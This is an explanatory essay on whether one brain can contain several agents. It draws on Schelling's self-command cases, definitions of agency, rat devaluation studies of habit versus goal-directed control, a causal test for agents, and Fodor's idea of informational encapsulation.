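# Criteria for individuating subagents within one brain

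## What would it mean for one brain to contain several agents?

People often describe themselves as divided, saying that part of them wants to go and part of them wants to stay. This is mostly a figure of speech, but some philosophers, psychologists and economists have asked whether one human brain might contain several agents, roughly as a company has several employees. Such agents are usually called subagents. Whether any exist depends on what a system must be like to count as an agent, and there is less agreement about that than the everyday use of the word suggests.

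A dieter wants to lose weight, but she also wants the cake in her kitchen cupboard. After breakfast, when she is not hungry, she locks the cupboard and gives the key to a friend, because she knows that by ten at night she will want the cake more than she wants to lose weight. At ten she rings the friend and asks for the key.

*The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), describes dozens of ordinary cases of people in conflict with themselves. A sleeper puts the alarm clock across the room, a smoker grinds up his cigarettes in disgust and three hours later goes looking for an open shop, and a saver accepts a lower rate of interest from a bank that will stop him from spending his Christmas money early. Schelling wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one who wants a lean body and another who wants dessert. An important question is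 whether such people literally have two selves or only behave as if they do.

### What an agent is

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) gives a working definition of an agent as a distinguished entity, inside a strictly larger system, that shows perception, action and goal-directedness. Biehl adapted it from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and cognitive science and found that they shared the idea of an agent as a system, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm.

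The definition includes a "distinguished entity" because something has to do the perceiving and acting. Many things hold together without being agents, such as Biehl's example of a soap bubble. He proposes to count a pattern as one entity when every part of it makes every other part more probable, and a bubble passes that test as well as an animal does. By a "strictly larger system" he means that something besides the agent exists for as long as the agent does. Most writers would call this the "environment", but Biehl's looser phrase suits the present question because the larger system can be a brain.

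Perception Biehl includes mainly because most earlier definitions do. Action is harder. A man who falls off a cliff and a man who dives from it follow much the same path under the same gravity, and only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues considered whether the agent is the party that supplies the energy, and gave that up because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence, which would have trouble telling the diver from the falling man. Their own answer is that an agent modulates its dealings with its environment. Write S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment:

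dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

The top two lines are symmetrical and describe ordinary two-way influence. Q stands for the conditions under which that influence occurs, and p for some of those conditions. In the last line, the system itself changes p over a period T, which the environment typically does not do. The diver's leap changes p from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The dieter's lock similarly changes the conditions under which the cake and her evening appetite will interact at ten o'clock, while leaving both as they were.

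The remaining condition is goal-directedness, which is roughly choosing behaviour because of its consequences, so that the behaviour changes when the consequences do. The tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease starts in her own body, but Barandiaran and colleagues deny that it is an action, because it answers to no goal or norm of hers. When a mother warms her kitten, the warming serves the kitten's need but isn't the kitten's action, because the mother does it. A bacterium that regulates its swimming to reach food meets all their conditions. Biehl formally defines entity, action and perception, but openly offers no formal definition of goal-directedness. This gap matters for subagents, because people agree that the dieter's craving arises in her brain and can move her hand, but dispute whether some system there has a goal.

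Biehl also calls his definition weak, since it lets any goal belong to any agent. Stronger definitions require that the goal be the agent's own, for instance by helping to keep the agent in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues give a definition of this kind, in which a genuine agent generates its own norms and separates itself from its surroundings, as a cell does when it rebuilds its membrane. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the idea to everything from protocells to human beings. On a strict reading, few, if any, subagents would qualify, because no circuit in the dieter's head keeps itself alive. But the 2009 paper also allows for norms that belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns, so a persistent enough habit might still qualify.

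The same paper says that an agent acts as a whole and is not driven by internal modules. If an isolated craving circuit moved the dieter's hand to the cupboard, then by this standard she was not the agent of that movement. So it is not obvious that a whole and its parts can both be agents. Others see no bar to agents containing agents. Biehl's more controversial examples of agents include companies and nation states, which certainly have agents inside them. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a group of people can count as an autonomous agent if one starts from autonomy, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, but not if one starts from the concept of intention.

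### Subagents and things easily taken for them

A subagent is an agent that is part, but not the whole, of a larger system, here one brain or one person. Its surroundings would consist largely of the rest of the brain, so it would mostly perceive signals from other tissue and act by sending signals back. It might never move a muscle directly. A partition is a division of one brain into the systems that count as its agents, which do not overlap unless the text says otherwise. Dividing the dieter into a system that plans and a system that craves is one partition, and leaving her whole is another.

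"Module" and "brain region" are related to "agent" but mean different things. A module is a specialised part of the mind or brain with its own job. The system people use to recognise faces has a job, but there is no sign that it pursues anything. A bacterium is an agent but not a module, because it is not part of a mind or brain. A brain region is an area of tissue that anatomists define by position and structure, so the cerebellum would be a region whatever it did. Speech depends on regions some distance apart, so a module for speech, if there is one, need not be a single region.

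A person has a name, debts and rights, and keeps them under general anaesthetic while perceiving and doing nothing. A conscious subject is a being that has experiences. The patient with the tremor feels her hand shake, so she experiences the movement without being its agent. Someone who scratches her hives in her sleep, a case Schelling discusses, is closer to the reverse, because the scratching seems aimed at relief but she may not be aware of it. Evidence that a brain contains a second module is therefore not yet evidence of a second agent, and a second agent, if there were one, would not have to be a second person or have experiences.

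Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, uses the word "agent" in an unusual sense in *The Society of Mind* (1986), the best-known book in the area. In its *Glossary and Bibliography*, he applies the word to any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand on its own. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes his account of Builder, a system for stacking children's blocks that he, Seymour Papert and their students assembled from Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other small programs. Grasp is an agent in Minsky's sense but not in the usual sense, because it has no desires.

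Minsky's "difference-engine" comes closer to the ordinary sense of "agent". It is an assembly of parts that contains a description of a desired state and acts to bring the present state nearer to it. Minsky defined goals in terms of difference-engines so that he could speak of a goal without mentioning a person who has it, and he allowed that the many assemblies in one person may have different goals without her knowing. But he did not picture them as little people, and he reserved the word "community" for groups of human beings to avoid suggesting that a mind resembles such a group.

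### Three questions

Arguments about subagents tend to conflate three questions: whether a given system is an agent, how many agents the brain contains, and where one agent stops and the next begins.

Whether a brain contains subagents, how many it contains and where their borders lie are separate questions. Suppose a neuroscientist showed that a dieter's craving comes from a circuit that fully meets Biehl's definition. She would know that the brain contains at least one subagent, but not whether the planning comes from another or whether the dieter as a whole also counts, so the total could be one, two or three. Subagents can also be counted without knowing their borders. Schelling's two selves can be counted from their conduct, since one locks the cupboard and the other telephones for the key, but nobody has said which neurons belong to which self, and both may use the same neurons at different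 times.

Biehl illustrates a border in time with a simple model of how a thing can persist without staying in one place. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. After several steps it occupies none of the cells it started in, but people still call it the same glider. When two gliders collide, methods that identify patterns one moment at a time cannot determine whether a glider that emerges is either of the originals. A subagent could likewise be active in different tissue at different times, in which case a map of brain regions would be a poor guide to it.

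Spatial borders are no easier to draw. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can group almost anything together, such as the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp that make up a "workplace". It is hard to justify one division over the others, in a brain as much as in an office. Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that if an observer has to draw an agent's border, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to draw hers, and so on without end. They conclude that real agents must draw their own borders.

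### One divided agent, or several that share a body

On one view, the dieter is a single agent whose preferences conflict. She has one memory, one set of beliefs and one capacity to plan, but what she wants most changes with the hour and with how close the cake is. Economists can describe this as a change in discounting, the practice of valuing a benefit less the further off it is. At breakfast she gives next summer's weight nearly its full value. By ten at night her discount rate is much steeper, and next summer's weight counts for almost nothing beside a slice of cake. A single sensible agent who foresaw this lapse would lock the cupboard. Schelling considered this reading in 1980 and thought it strained in the extreme cases, because someone who ignores what he will feel tomorrow would need a discount rate of 100 per cent an hour or even a minute, which compounds to an annual rate too large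 for Schelling's calculator.

A defender of the single agent can add that feeling divided is weak evidence of being divided. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* warns against expecting people who see themselves in an unusual way to have unusual motivations to match. One example it gives of this expectation is the idea that dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several identities, is a civil war in the mind.

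On the other view, the dieter is a group of agents that share a body. The fullest statement is again Schelling's, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling 1982), a lecture given two years after the first paper. He describes selves that take turns in command, each with strong views about what happens during the other's turn. They can hardly bargain because they are never present together, and he thinks their dealings resemble a strategic game more than one person's attempt to do the best she can. The self in charge at breakfast may keep no cake in the house, giving up even the slice she could have enjoyed without regret, because the self in charge at ten would not stop at one slice.

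A more recent version, Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), starts from many drives sharing one body. The drives all exist at the same time rather than one after another. A person who tried to eat, kiss and sing at once would choke, so these drives compete for the use of the mouth. Evidence for one kind of coalition need not be evidence for the other.

Schelling does not count every change of heart as a change of self. Someone may want company in the evening and solitude in the morning without despising either wish. In his test case, a traveller booking a hotel room knows that he will want to watch the late film. Normally he would ask for a room with a television, but if he has the dieter's trouble, he asks for one without. Schelling imagines that the ordinary traveller has a referee who gives each passing wish its due, and thinks that the troubled traveller has none. The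 disagreement between the two pictures is probably best understood as one about whether there is such a referee. If some system in the dieter weighs the cake against the diet, it is natural to call her one agent with a disorderly ranking. If nothing in her does, it is at least an open question whether she is two.

When pressed, Schelling insisted only that people behave as if they contained several agents, though he also wondered whether there was any reason to rule out that they literally do. Minsky compares the two views in the section of his book titled *One Self or Many?* and remarks that people are never wholly satisfied with either.

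Whether the dieter counts as one agent or two has practical consequences. If she is one, she may need to make her preferences consistent; if she is two, she may do better to use the skills people use to manage each other, as Schelling advised. The choice also affects what others owe her and what they may hold her to. As Schelling described American law, a residential weight-loss camp must release a client who demands to leave, whatever she signed on arrival, because nobody can make a binding contract with herself. The friend with the key has no such rule and must decide which request to honour. Anyone who hopes to infer a person's values from her brain, as June Ku proposes, also has to know whether to look for one ranking or two. Schelling doubted that there was any agreed way to weigh two rankings against each other, just as many economists doubt that anyone can compare the pleasures of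 two different people.

Four criteria recur in arguments over whether a system in the brain is a separate agent. The first is whether the system has a goal of its own. The second is whether it is unable to use information that the rest of the brain holds. The third is whether attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict its behavior. The fourth is whether it conflicts with other systems. For example, whatever makes a dieter lock the cupboard in the morning seems to conflict with whatever sends the dieter to the telephone to order food at ten that night.

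## Does pursuing its own goal make a brain system an agent?

The best reason for calling the dieter's craving an agent is that it is a craving for something the rest of her has decided against. But a system can have a goal in a very weak sense. A thermostat set to 20 degrees senses when the room is colder than that and switches on the heater, which brings the room towards the target temperature. It would count as one of Minsky's difference-engines. Brains have many systems like this, including the ones that regulate body temperature and breathing, but people who wonder whether a brain contains several agents do not usually have those in mind.

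Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that the thermostat would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, and the room would get colder. They compare it to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would adapt, charging something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

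One could therefore require flexible means, so that a system with the goal of a warm room tries something else when the heater breaks. Another possible requirement is sensitivity to consequences, so that the system drops an action that no longer brings the result, or whose result is no longer worth having. A third is a model of the world from which the system can work out what an untried action would do. A system can meet some of these requirements without the others, since trial and error will eventually make behaviour sensitive to its consequences without any model. Richard Ngo's much longer list, which Kenton and colleagues cite, includes self-awareness, planning and coherence, and probably no part of a brain would satisfy it. Experimenters know best how to test sensitivity to consequences, and they have done so mostly on rats.

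### Spoiling the food

*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes the standard experiment, called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food, some with moderate training (for example, four daily sessions) and others with extensive training (for example, fifteen). The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, often by letting the rats eat some and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill, or by letting them eat until they are full. Finally, the experimenter returns the rats to the lever and counts how often they press it.

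No food arrives during this last stage. If it did, the rat might press less simply because it had found, by pressing, that the lever now brings something nasty. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings the pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having.

The experiment distinguishes between two old theories of learning. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, but that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. If so, a rat that no longer wants the pellets should keep pressing. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, so the rat should stop. After moderate training, rats press much less for the pellets they no longer want, which fits Tolman's theory, and psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. After extensive training they keep pressing, which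 fits Thorndike's, and psychologists call this a habit.

Habitual behavior isn't necessarily stupid. Drummond and Niv point out that an action becomes habitual because it has consistently led to good results, and that habits can depend closely on the surroundings. Someone walking home out of habit still turns at the correct corner. After she moves house, she may make the same turn while talking to a friend and head toward her old address. Her habit then resembles the thermostat wired to a cooler.

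### The circuits behind the two kinds of control

Brain damage can remove either kind of control and leave the other. Several relevant experiments concern the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and is important in choosing actions. Drummond and Niv summarise work in which experimenters damaged the outer upper part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, in rats and then trained them extensively. Control rats, which had sham surgery, kept pressing for devalued food. The rats with lesions pressed less, as though they had been trained only moderately. Blocking dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the same area during training had a similar effect.

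Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found a matching division at the front of the brain. They compared how damage to two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex affected rats after limited and extended training. Rats without the prelimbic area were insensitive to the value of the food at both stages, although normal rats are sensitive after limited training. Rats with infralimbic damage showed the opposite effect, remaining sensitive even after extended training. This double dissociation is stronger evidence than either result alone. If only prelimbic damage had an effect, goal-directed control might simply be the more fragile use of a single system. That explanation is hard to apply to both results, because each kind of control would have to be more fragile than the other.

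Brain regions map less neatly onto kinds of control than this suggests. In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) report that the prelimbic area's role is temporary. Destroying the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the striatum, abolishes sensitivity to devaluation, but inflaming it can make goal-directed control excessive. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* describes rats that kept their goal-directed control under a training schedule that reliably produces habits, and that worked harder for food than rats with sham surgery. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, which reports recordings from both parts of the striatum, differences between individual rats in sensitivity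 to devaluation did not correspond to any substantial degree with activity there. Lesion studies show that certain tissue is necessary for a certain kind of control, but not that the tissue contains the whole system that has that control.

### Two controllers and a rule for choosing between them

Why should a brain have both kinds of control? Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, answered with a model from reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn from reward which actions to take. Two controllers estimate the same quantity, Q(s, a), which is the probability of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on:

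Q(s, a) = R(s), if s is a final situation

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

Here R(s) is the chance that a final situation s brings reward, and T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is over every situation s′ that could come next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose that pressing a lever always drops a pellet into a tray and that the rat must then go to the tray. One controller, which Daw and colleagues link to the prefrontal cortex, stores the structure of the task and searches through it to work out what each action is worth. If eating the pellet is worth 1, then going to the tray and pressing the lever are each worth 1. If illness in the home cage makes the pellet worthless, the next search gives 0 for both actions. The other controller, which they link to the dorsolateral striatum, stores only the value of each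 action. It has learned by trial and error that pressing is worth 1, and it adjusts that value when a press turns out better or worse than expected. Because the stored value contains no record of the pellets it came from, the illness leaves it at 1, and a rat under this controller goes on pressing.

When the controllers disagree, the model uses the estimate with the smaller variance, a measure of its uncertainty. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how strongly it favours the action with the highest estimated value. The less uncertain estimate may be the lower of the two, so a higher estimate does not give a controller priority.

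Both controllers' estimates are equally uncertain at first. Search does better early in training because each new experience immediately improves its estimates for the whole task, whereas an update to stored values moves back only one step at a time. But every step of a search adds some error. Daw and colleagues simulated about a hundred rewarded trials, averaged over 250 runs. With enough training, the stored value became the more reliable guide to pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while search remained the better guide to entering the tray, which is one step away. When they added a second action that earned a different food, there was less experience of each action, and search remained more reliable even for the lever. Consistent with this, rats trained with two actions and two foods remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training.

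This explanation is elegant, but it mostly accounts for results that were already known. The researchers aimed to match the pattern of those results rather than the exact rates of pressing. To keep the model simple, they assumed that the controllers were strictly separate, though they acknowledged that the tissue is intertwined. They had little evidence about what arbitrates between the controllers. Two candidates were the anterior cingulate cortex and the infralimbic area that Killcross and Coutureau had damaged.

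### Two agents, or one with two methods?

There is some reason to count the controllers as two agents. They can favor different actions, and after a lesion either one can control the animal without the other. Drummond and Niv describe a rivalry between them. If an agent is anything that can control a body, the rat seems to have two.

But the two controllers have the same goals. Daw and colleagues say that both "are pursuing identical rational ends", and they contrast this with the idea in economics that emotional impulses interfere with a more rational planner. After devaluation, only one controller has taken account of the change in the food. Similarly, a traveller who has memorised the timetable and also looks at the departure board may get two different departure times for her train, but she is still one traveller with one out-of-date source.

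Control also switches quickly between the two systems, which is awkward for the view that they are two agents. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues that Drummond and Niv describe, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were tested full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. On the two-agent view, one agent starts a short task and another abandons it halfway through. It seems more natural to say that a single rat used a method requiring little computation for the lever, the step further from the food, and a method requiring more for the chain.

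The model's referee differs from the one Schelling thought his troubled traveller lacked. Schelling's referee would give each wish appropriate weight, whereas the model's compares the reliability of two estimates of the same thing, so it could work perfectly even in someone whose wishes were in chaos.

The dieter's two sides also don't divide into one that plans and one that acts from habit. She locked the cupboard in the morning, and at ten that night she telephones the friend who has the key. Unless she does this every night, she can't have learned it as a habit, so she must have worked out that calling would get her the key and that the key would get her the cake. Her craving is using the same capacity to plan that she used to lock the cupboard. The craving might be a habit if she instead went to the cupboard every night whether or not she was hungry.

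### Habits that would not form

The experiments above used rats. Training people to form habits has proved surprisingly difficult. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* and found one published study, with 31 participants, in which extensive training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. They then reported five attempts of their own, all of which failed.

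In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students so. Students with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. Responses to its signal fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist that was still connected. Longer training made no significant difference to this contrast.

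A second version used loud noises instead of shocks and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal. Responding fell by 79 per cent on the harmless side and not at all on the other side. The group with 48 trials differed from the group with four in the predicted direction, but the group with 96 did not. In a third experiment, 43 people responded to some pictures 32 times and to others 160 times over three days, and the extra practice again did not produce stronger habits. The last two attempts repeated the original successful study and did not reproduce its result.

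People may still have a habit system despite these failures. The statistical evidence against an effect of training was weak in the shock experiment, and a few hundred trials are far fewer repetitions than years of driving the same route. But the failures do reveal a weakness in the test. A person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may just be bad at acting on what she knows, and the usual tests measure only the balance between habit and goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues think the second explanation may fit people with compulsive disorders, whose habits earlier researchers had often considered overactive. So insensitivity to devaluation is evidence that goal-directed control has failed on some occasion, but showing that another system produced the response requires further evidence.

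Later experiments have had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a game-like phone app, which people used in their everyday lives, made them less sensitive to devaluation. Two of its findings do not fit the standard account well. More engaged participants had more practice and more rewards, yet were more likely to remain goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, stored-value learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than habit, while model-based learning was associated with neither. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and about 30 per cent from another, and they have not yet checked whether the task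 agrees with other measures of habit.

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, accept that the theory has brought psychology, neuroscience and machine learning together, but warn that splitting learning into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask. Supporters of the split concede some of this. Drummond and Niv think the brain probably uses other methods too, such as recalling one past episode and repeating what worked. Daw and colleagues note that an efficient system would search a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values for the rest. It isn't obvious how many controllers such a mixture contains. Anyone who counts one agent for each method would have to revise the count whenever psychologists found another method or merged two old ones.

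### A causal test for agents

Devaluation tests whole animals, so studying one system inside an animal requires a more general test. Kenton and colleagues propose one that applies to anything: a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that settles what it does in each situation, when its actions came to have different effects. This causal definition depends on what the system would have done otherwise as well as what it actually does. Other measures attribute a goal to a system when doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict or describe. These are based only on what the system actually does, and may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

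Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. So the chance of getting the cheese is

if it goes right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

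if it goes left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that knows this should go left.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness p, the one for getting the cheese is q, and the one for its choice is its decision rule. Moving the cheese on every trial changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about, whereas moving it once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, changes an object-level variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

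The test is to change one mechanism while holding all the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. If it does, there may be an agent. A further step identifies the agent's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, as long as its choices have some effect on whether it gets it. Getting the cheese is therefore what Kenton and colleagues call a utility, something the agent values for its own sake. They prove that the procedure identifies the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

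### Trying the test on part of a brain

Suppose we apply this to the dorsolateral circuit of a rat that has pressed a lever for weeks. The circuit's choice is how strongly to prompt a press. That choice leads to the press, then a pellet, then a dopamine signal that returns to the circuit and adjusts its stored values. The experimenter now rewires the lever so that pellets arrive only when the rat doesn't press it.

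For the first few minutes, the stored value of pressing would hardly change, and the circuit would fail the test. After many trials without a pellet, the value would fall and the circuit would prompt fewer presses. Whether the circuit counts as an agent therefore depends on how long one waits. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result. They say a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Likewise, they count the process that trains an artificial learning system as an agent, but not usually the trained system once its policy is frozen. If the experimenter blocked the dopamine signal after training, the rat's circuit would be frozen in much the same way.

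The experimenter has to choose which variables to include as well as a timescale. Suppose she breaks the link between pellets and dopamine, and the circuit then stops adjusting to how the lever delivers pellets but still adjusts to whatever now produces dopamine. By the test, the circuit's goal is the dopamine signal, and pellets were only a means to it. The rat wants food, so the circuit appears to have a goal of its own. But if she had left dopamine off her list of variables, the procedure would have identified pellets as the circuit's goal, the same as the rat's. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes, and their procedure cannot determine which ones to include.

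The number of agents can also depend on this choice. They discuss a learning program with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the detailed description, there are two agents, because the actor's goal is a high score from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. In a coarser description that leaves out the critic and its advice, there is one agent, whose goal is reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

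They also admit that their procedure goes wrong when agents share a goal. In one of their cases, a human and a robot work towards the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The two controllers also share their goals, on Daw and colleagues' account, so the procedure might well merge them. But it would also merge two people who shared their goals, so this result could not settle whether the controllers are one agent.

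There is also a practical difficulty, because devaluation changes what the food is worth, whereas the definition concerns a change in what actions bring about, and responses to these two changes can depend on different tissue. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, damaged the medial prefrontal cortex in rats and then altered how pressing was related to reward. They concluded that the region was not critical for adjusting to the alteration. Yet this region contains the prelimbic area, whose loss makes rats insensitive to devaluation. If goal-directedness has two components that depend on different parts of the brain, it is not clear which part should be put forward as the goal-directed subagent.

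### Whose goal is it?

An agent by definition has a goal, and that goal has to involve more than a set point. By that standard, a habit is not an agent while it runs, although the slower process that forms and revises habits may be.

A subagent's goal need not be unique to it. Two people who want exactly the same thing are still two people, and a subagent might in principle want just what the whole person wants. Agents are easier to tell apart when their goals differ, which is probably why it is so tempting to see two agents in the dieter. If the dieter's planning and craving both favoured salad, nobody would have a reason to ask whether they were separate agents.

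Having a goal that differs from the whole's is also not enough to make a system an agent. The dopamine-driven circuit may have such a goal in the formal sense, and so may the critic in the learning program, yet each serves something larger. A part that serves something larger can still be an agent, as a salesman is when he works for his commission while his firm aims for profit. But if the firm stopped paying him, he could argue, cheat or find another employer, and he could use anything he knew to do it. The circuit can only strengthen or weaken its existing responses, according to the signals that reach it.

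## Does being closed off from the rest of the brain make a system an agent?

The salesman can't use what his manager knows unless the manager tells him, which is part of what makes them two people. So perhaps a system in the brain is a separate agent when it can't access information in the rest of the brain. The rat's habit seems to fit this criterion, because what the rat learns about the pellets doesn't change the stored value of pressing the lever.

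### Information that cannot get in

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this kind of closure central to *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features of a mental module, including speed and automatic operation, and treated informational encapsulation as more or less essential. A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Fodor thought, for example, that the system that analyses the grammar of a heard sentence uses only the sounds and its own stock of grammatical rules.

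The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length end in arrowheads. The line whose arrowheads point inwards looks longer than the one whose arrowheads point outwards. Someone who measures both with a ruler will believe the lines are equal, but they will still look unequal to her. Her belief isn't available to whatever part of her visual system estimates their length.

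Information can also fail to get out of a system, which Fodor called limited central accessibility. A listener's brain probably builds up many descriptions of a sentence's sounds, words and grammar, but she is conscious only of what the sentence means. Limited accessibility is easy to confuse with encapsulation, but a system can have one without the other. A spy who reads all of her agency's files and never reports back is inaccessible to the agency, but she isn't encapsulated. A weather station that uses only its own instruments is encapsulated, even if it publishes all its workings and so is fully accessible.

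The dieter's craving is more like the spy. She may have no idea why she wants cake at ten at night, but whatever sends her to the telephone uses her knowledge of who has the key, what the friend's number is, and whether the friend is likely to be awake. If the craving is a separate agent, it has free use of her memory.

Early vision, the first stages of visual processing, shows that encapsulation is not enough to make a system an agent. Suppose someone offers a viewer £100 to see the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as equal. Even if she wants the money, the lines will look just as unequal as before. Her visual system doesn't change its output when the consequences change, so there is no sign that it produces that output for the sake of any consequence. This is partly because it is encapsulated, since a system can adjust to the results of its behaviour only if it gets information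 about them, either from the rest of the mind or through its own inputs.

Fodor himself thought that the systems that settle what a person believes could not be encapsulated, because anything she knows might be relevant. For example, he said that botany could in principle constrain astronomy. He said the same of practical reasoning. If he was right, the parts of the mind that do the most agent-like work are also the least encapsulated.

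Agents also don't have to be closed off in Fodor's sense. Imagine two doctors who look after the same patients, keep one set of notes and tell each other everything. One wants to send a patient home and the other wants to keep him in for a trial. They are plainly two agents, and would be even if they knew exactly the same facts. The doctors do share information only by talking and reading, so they lack what the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter calls direct interaction, in which one mental state affects another without going through outward action and perception. That lack may well matter to whether they are two agents, but it is a different kind of closure from Fodor's.

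### Does belief change what people see?

Early vision is a good counterexample only if it is closed off, and psychologists have argued about that since the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people reported that desirable objects looked closer, and people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one did. If desire and effort can change how things look, vision is using information from elsewhere in the mind.

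Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that such experiments do not show that cognition affects perception. The people with the heavy ball may have judged the target to be farther away because they found it harder to hit, without seeing it any differently. When Woods, Philbeck and Danoff told people in a follow-up study to go only by how far away the target looked, the effect of effort disappeared. Attention may explain other results, since things tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them.

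Many researchers, including Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) in *Perception, As You Make It*, disagreed with Firestone and Scholl's view that perception is separate from cognition. People partly control their own attention, which is a difficulty for this view. Discover's *Cognition and perception are separate after all* reports that Firestone and Scholl accept this but treat attention as a special case, because objects often attract it automatically. Their view has some merit, since a person can change what she sees by shutting her eyes, and nobody concludes from this that her visual system has access to her beliefs.

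It is harder to argue that hearing is a closed system. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Some understanding of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. The senses also affect each other. For example, a single flash accompanied by two beeps can look like two flashes. A system such as vision might therefore be closed to a person's beliefs but still be influenced by what she hears.

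The Müller-Lyer illusion is still evidence that vision is closed off from belief, because knowing the true lengths doesn't correct it. But a system that beliefs can't change within a few minutes may still be changed by experience over a lifetime. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to the illusion, and children are more susceptible than adults in both Western and non-Western societies. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich suggest that experience during a critical period of childhood shapes how susceptible a person becomes. They add that these findings don't show that an adult's beliefs can alter what she sees at the time.

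This dispute has limited bearing on the question of subagents. If the critics of encapsulation are right that wanting cake makes it look closer, then the dieter's vision is more open to influence from her desires than Fodor supposed. But the desire is still hers, and nobody has found a goal that belongs to her vision.

Other writers have kept the word "module" but loosened the requirement. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that plan and decide. Planning needs information from elsewhere, so he can't require Fodor's encapsulation, which he calls narrow-scope. He uses a wide-scope version, which allows a system to use some outside information but not all of it. A planning system would qualify if it could look up who has the key but had no access to the rules of grammar.

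A module in Carruthers's sense could well be an agent, since it could take in a good deal of information and plan with it. But it would be an agent because of what it can do with that information, not because it is closed off from other information. Wide-scope encapsulation is also a much less demanding requirement, and Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron object that this weaker notion of a module explains less about why brain damage can remove one ability and leave others intact.

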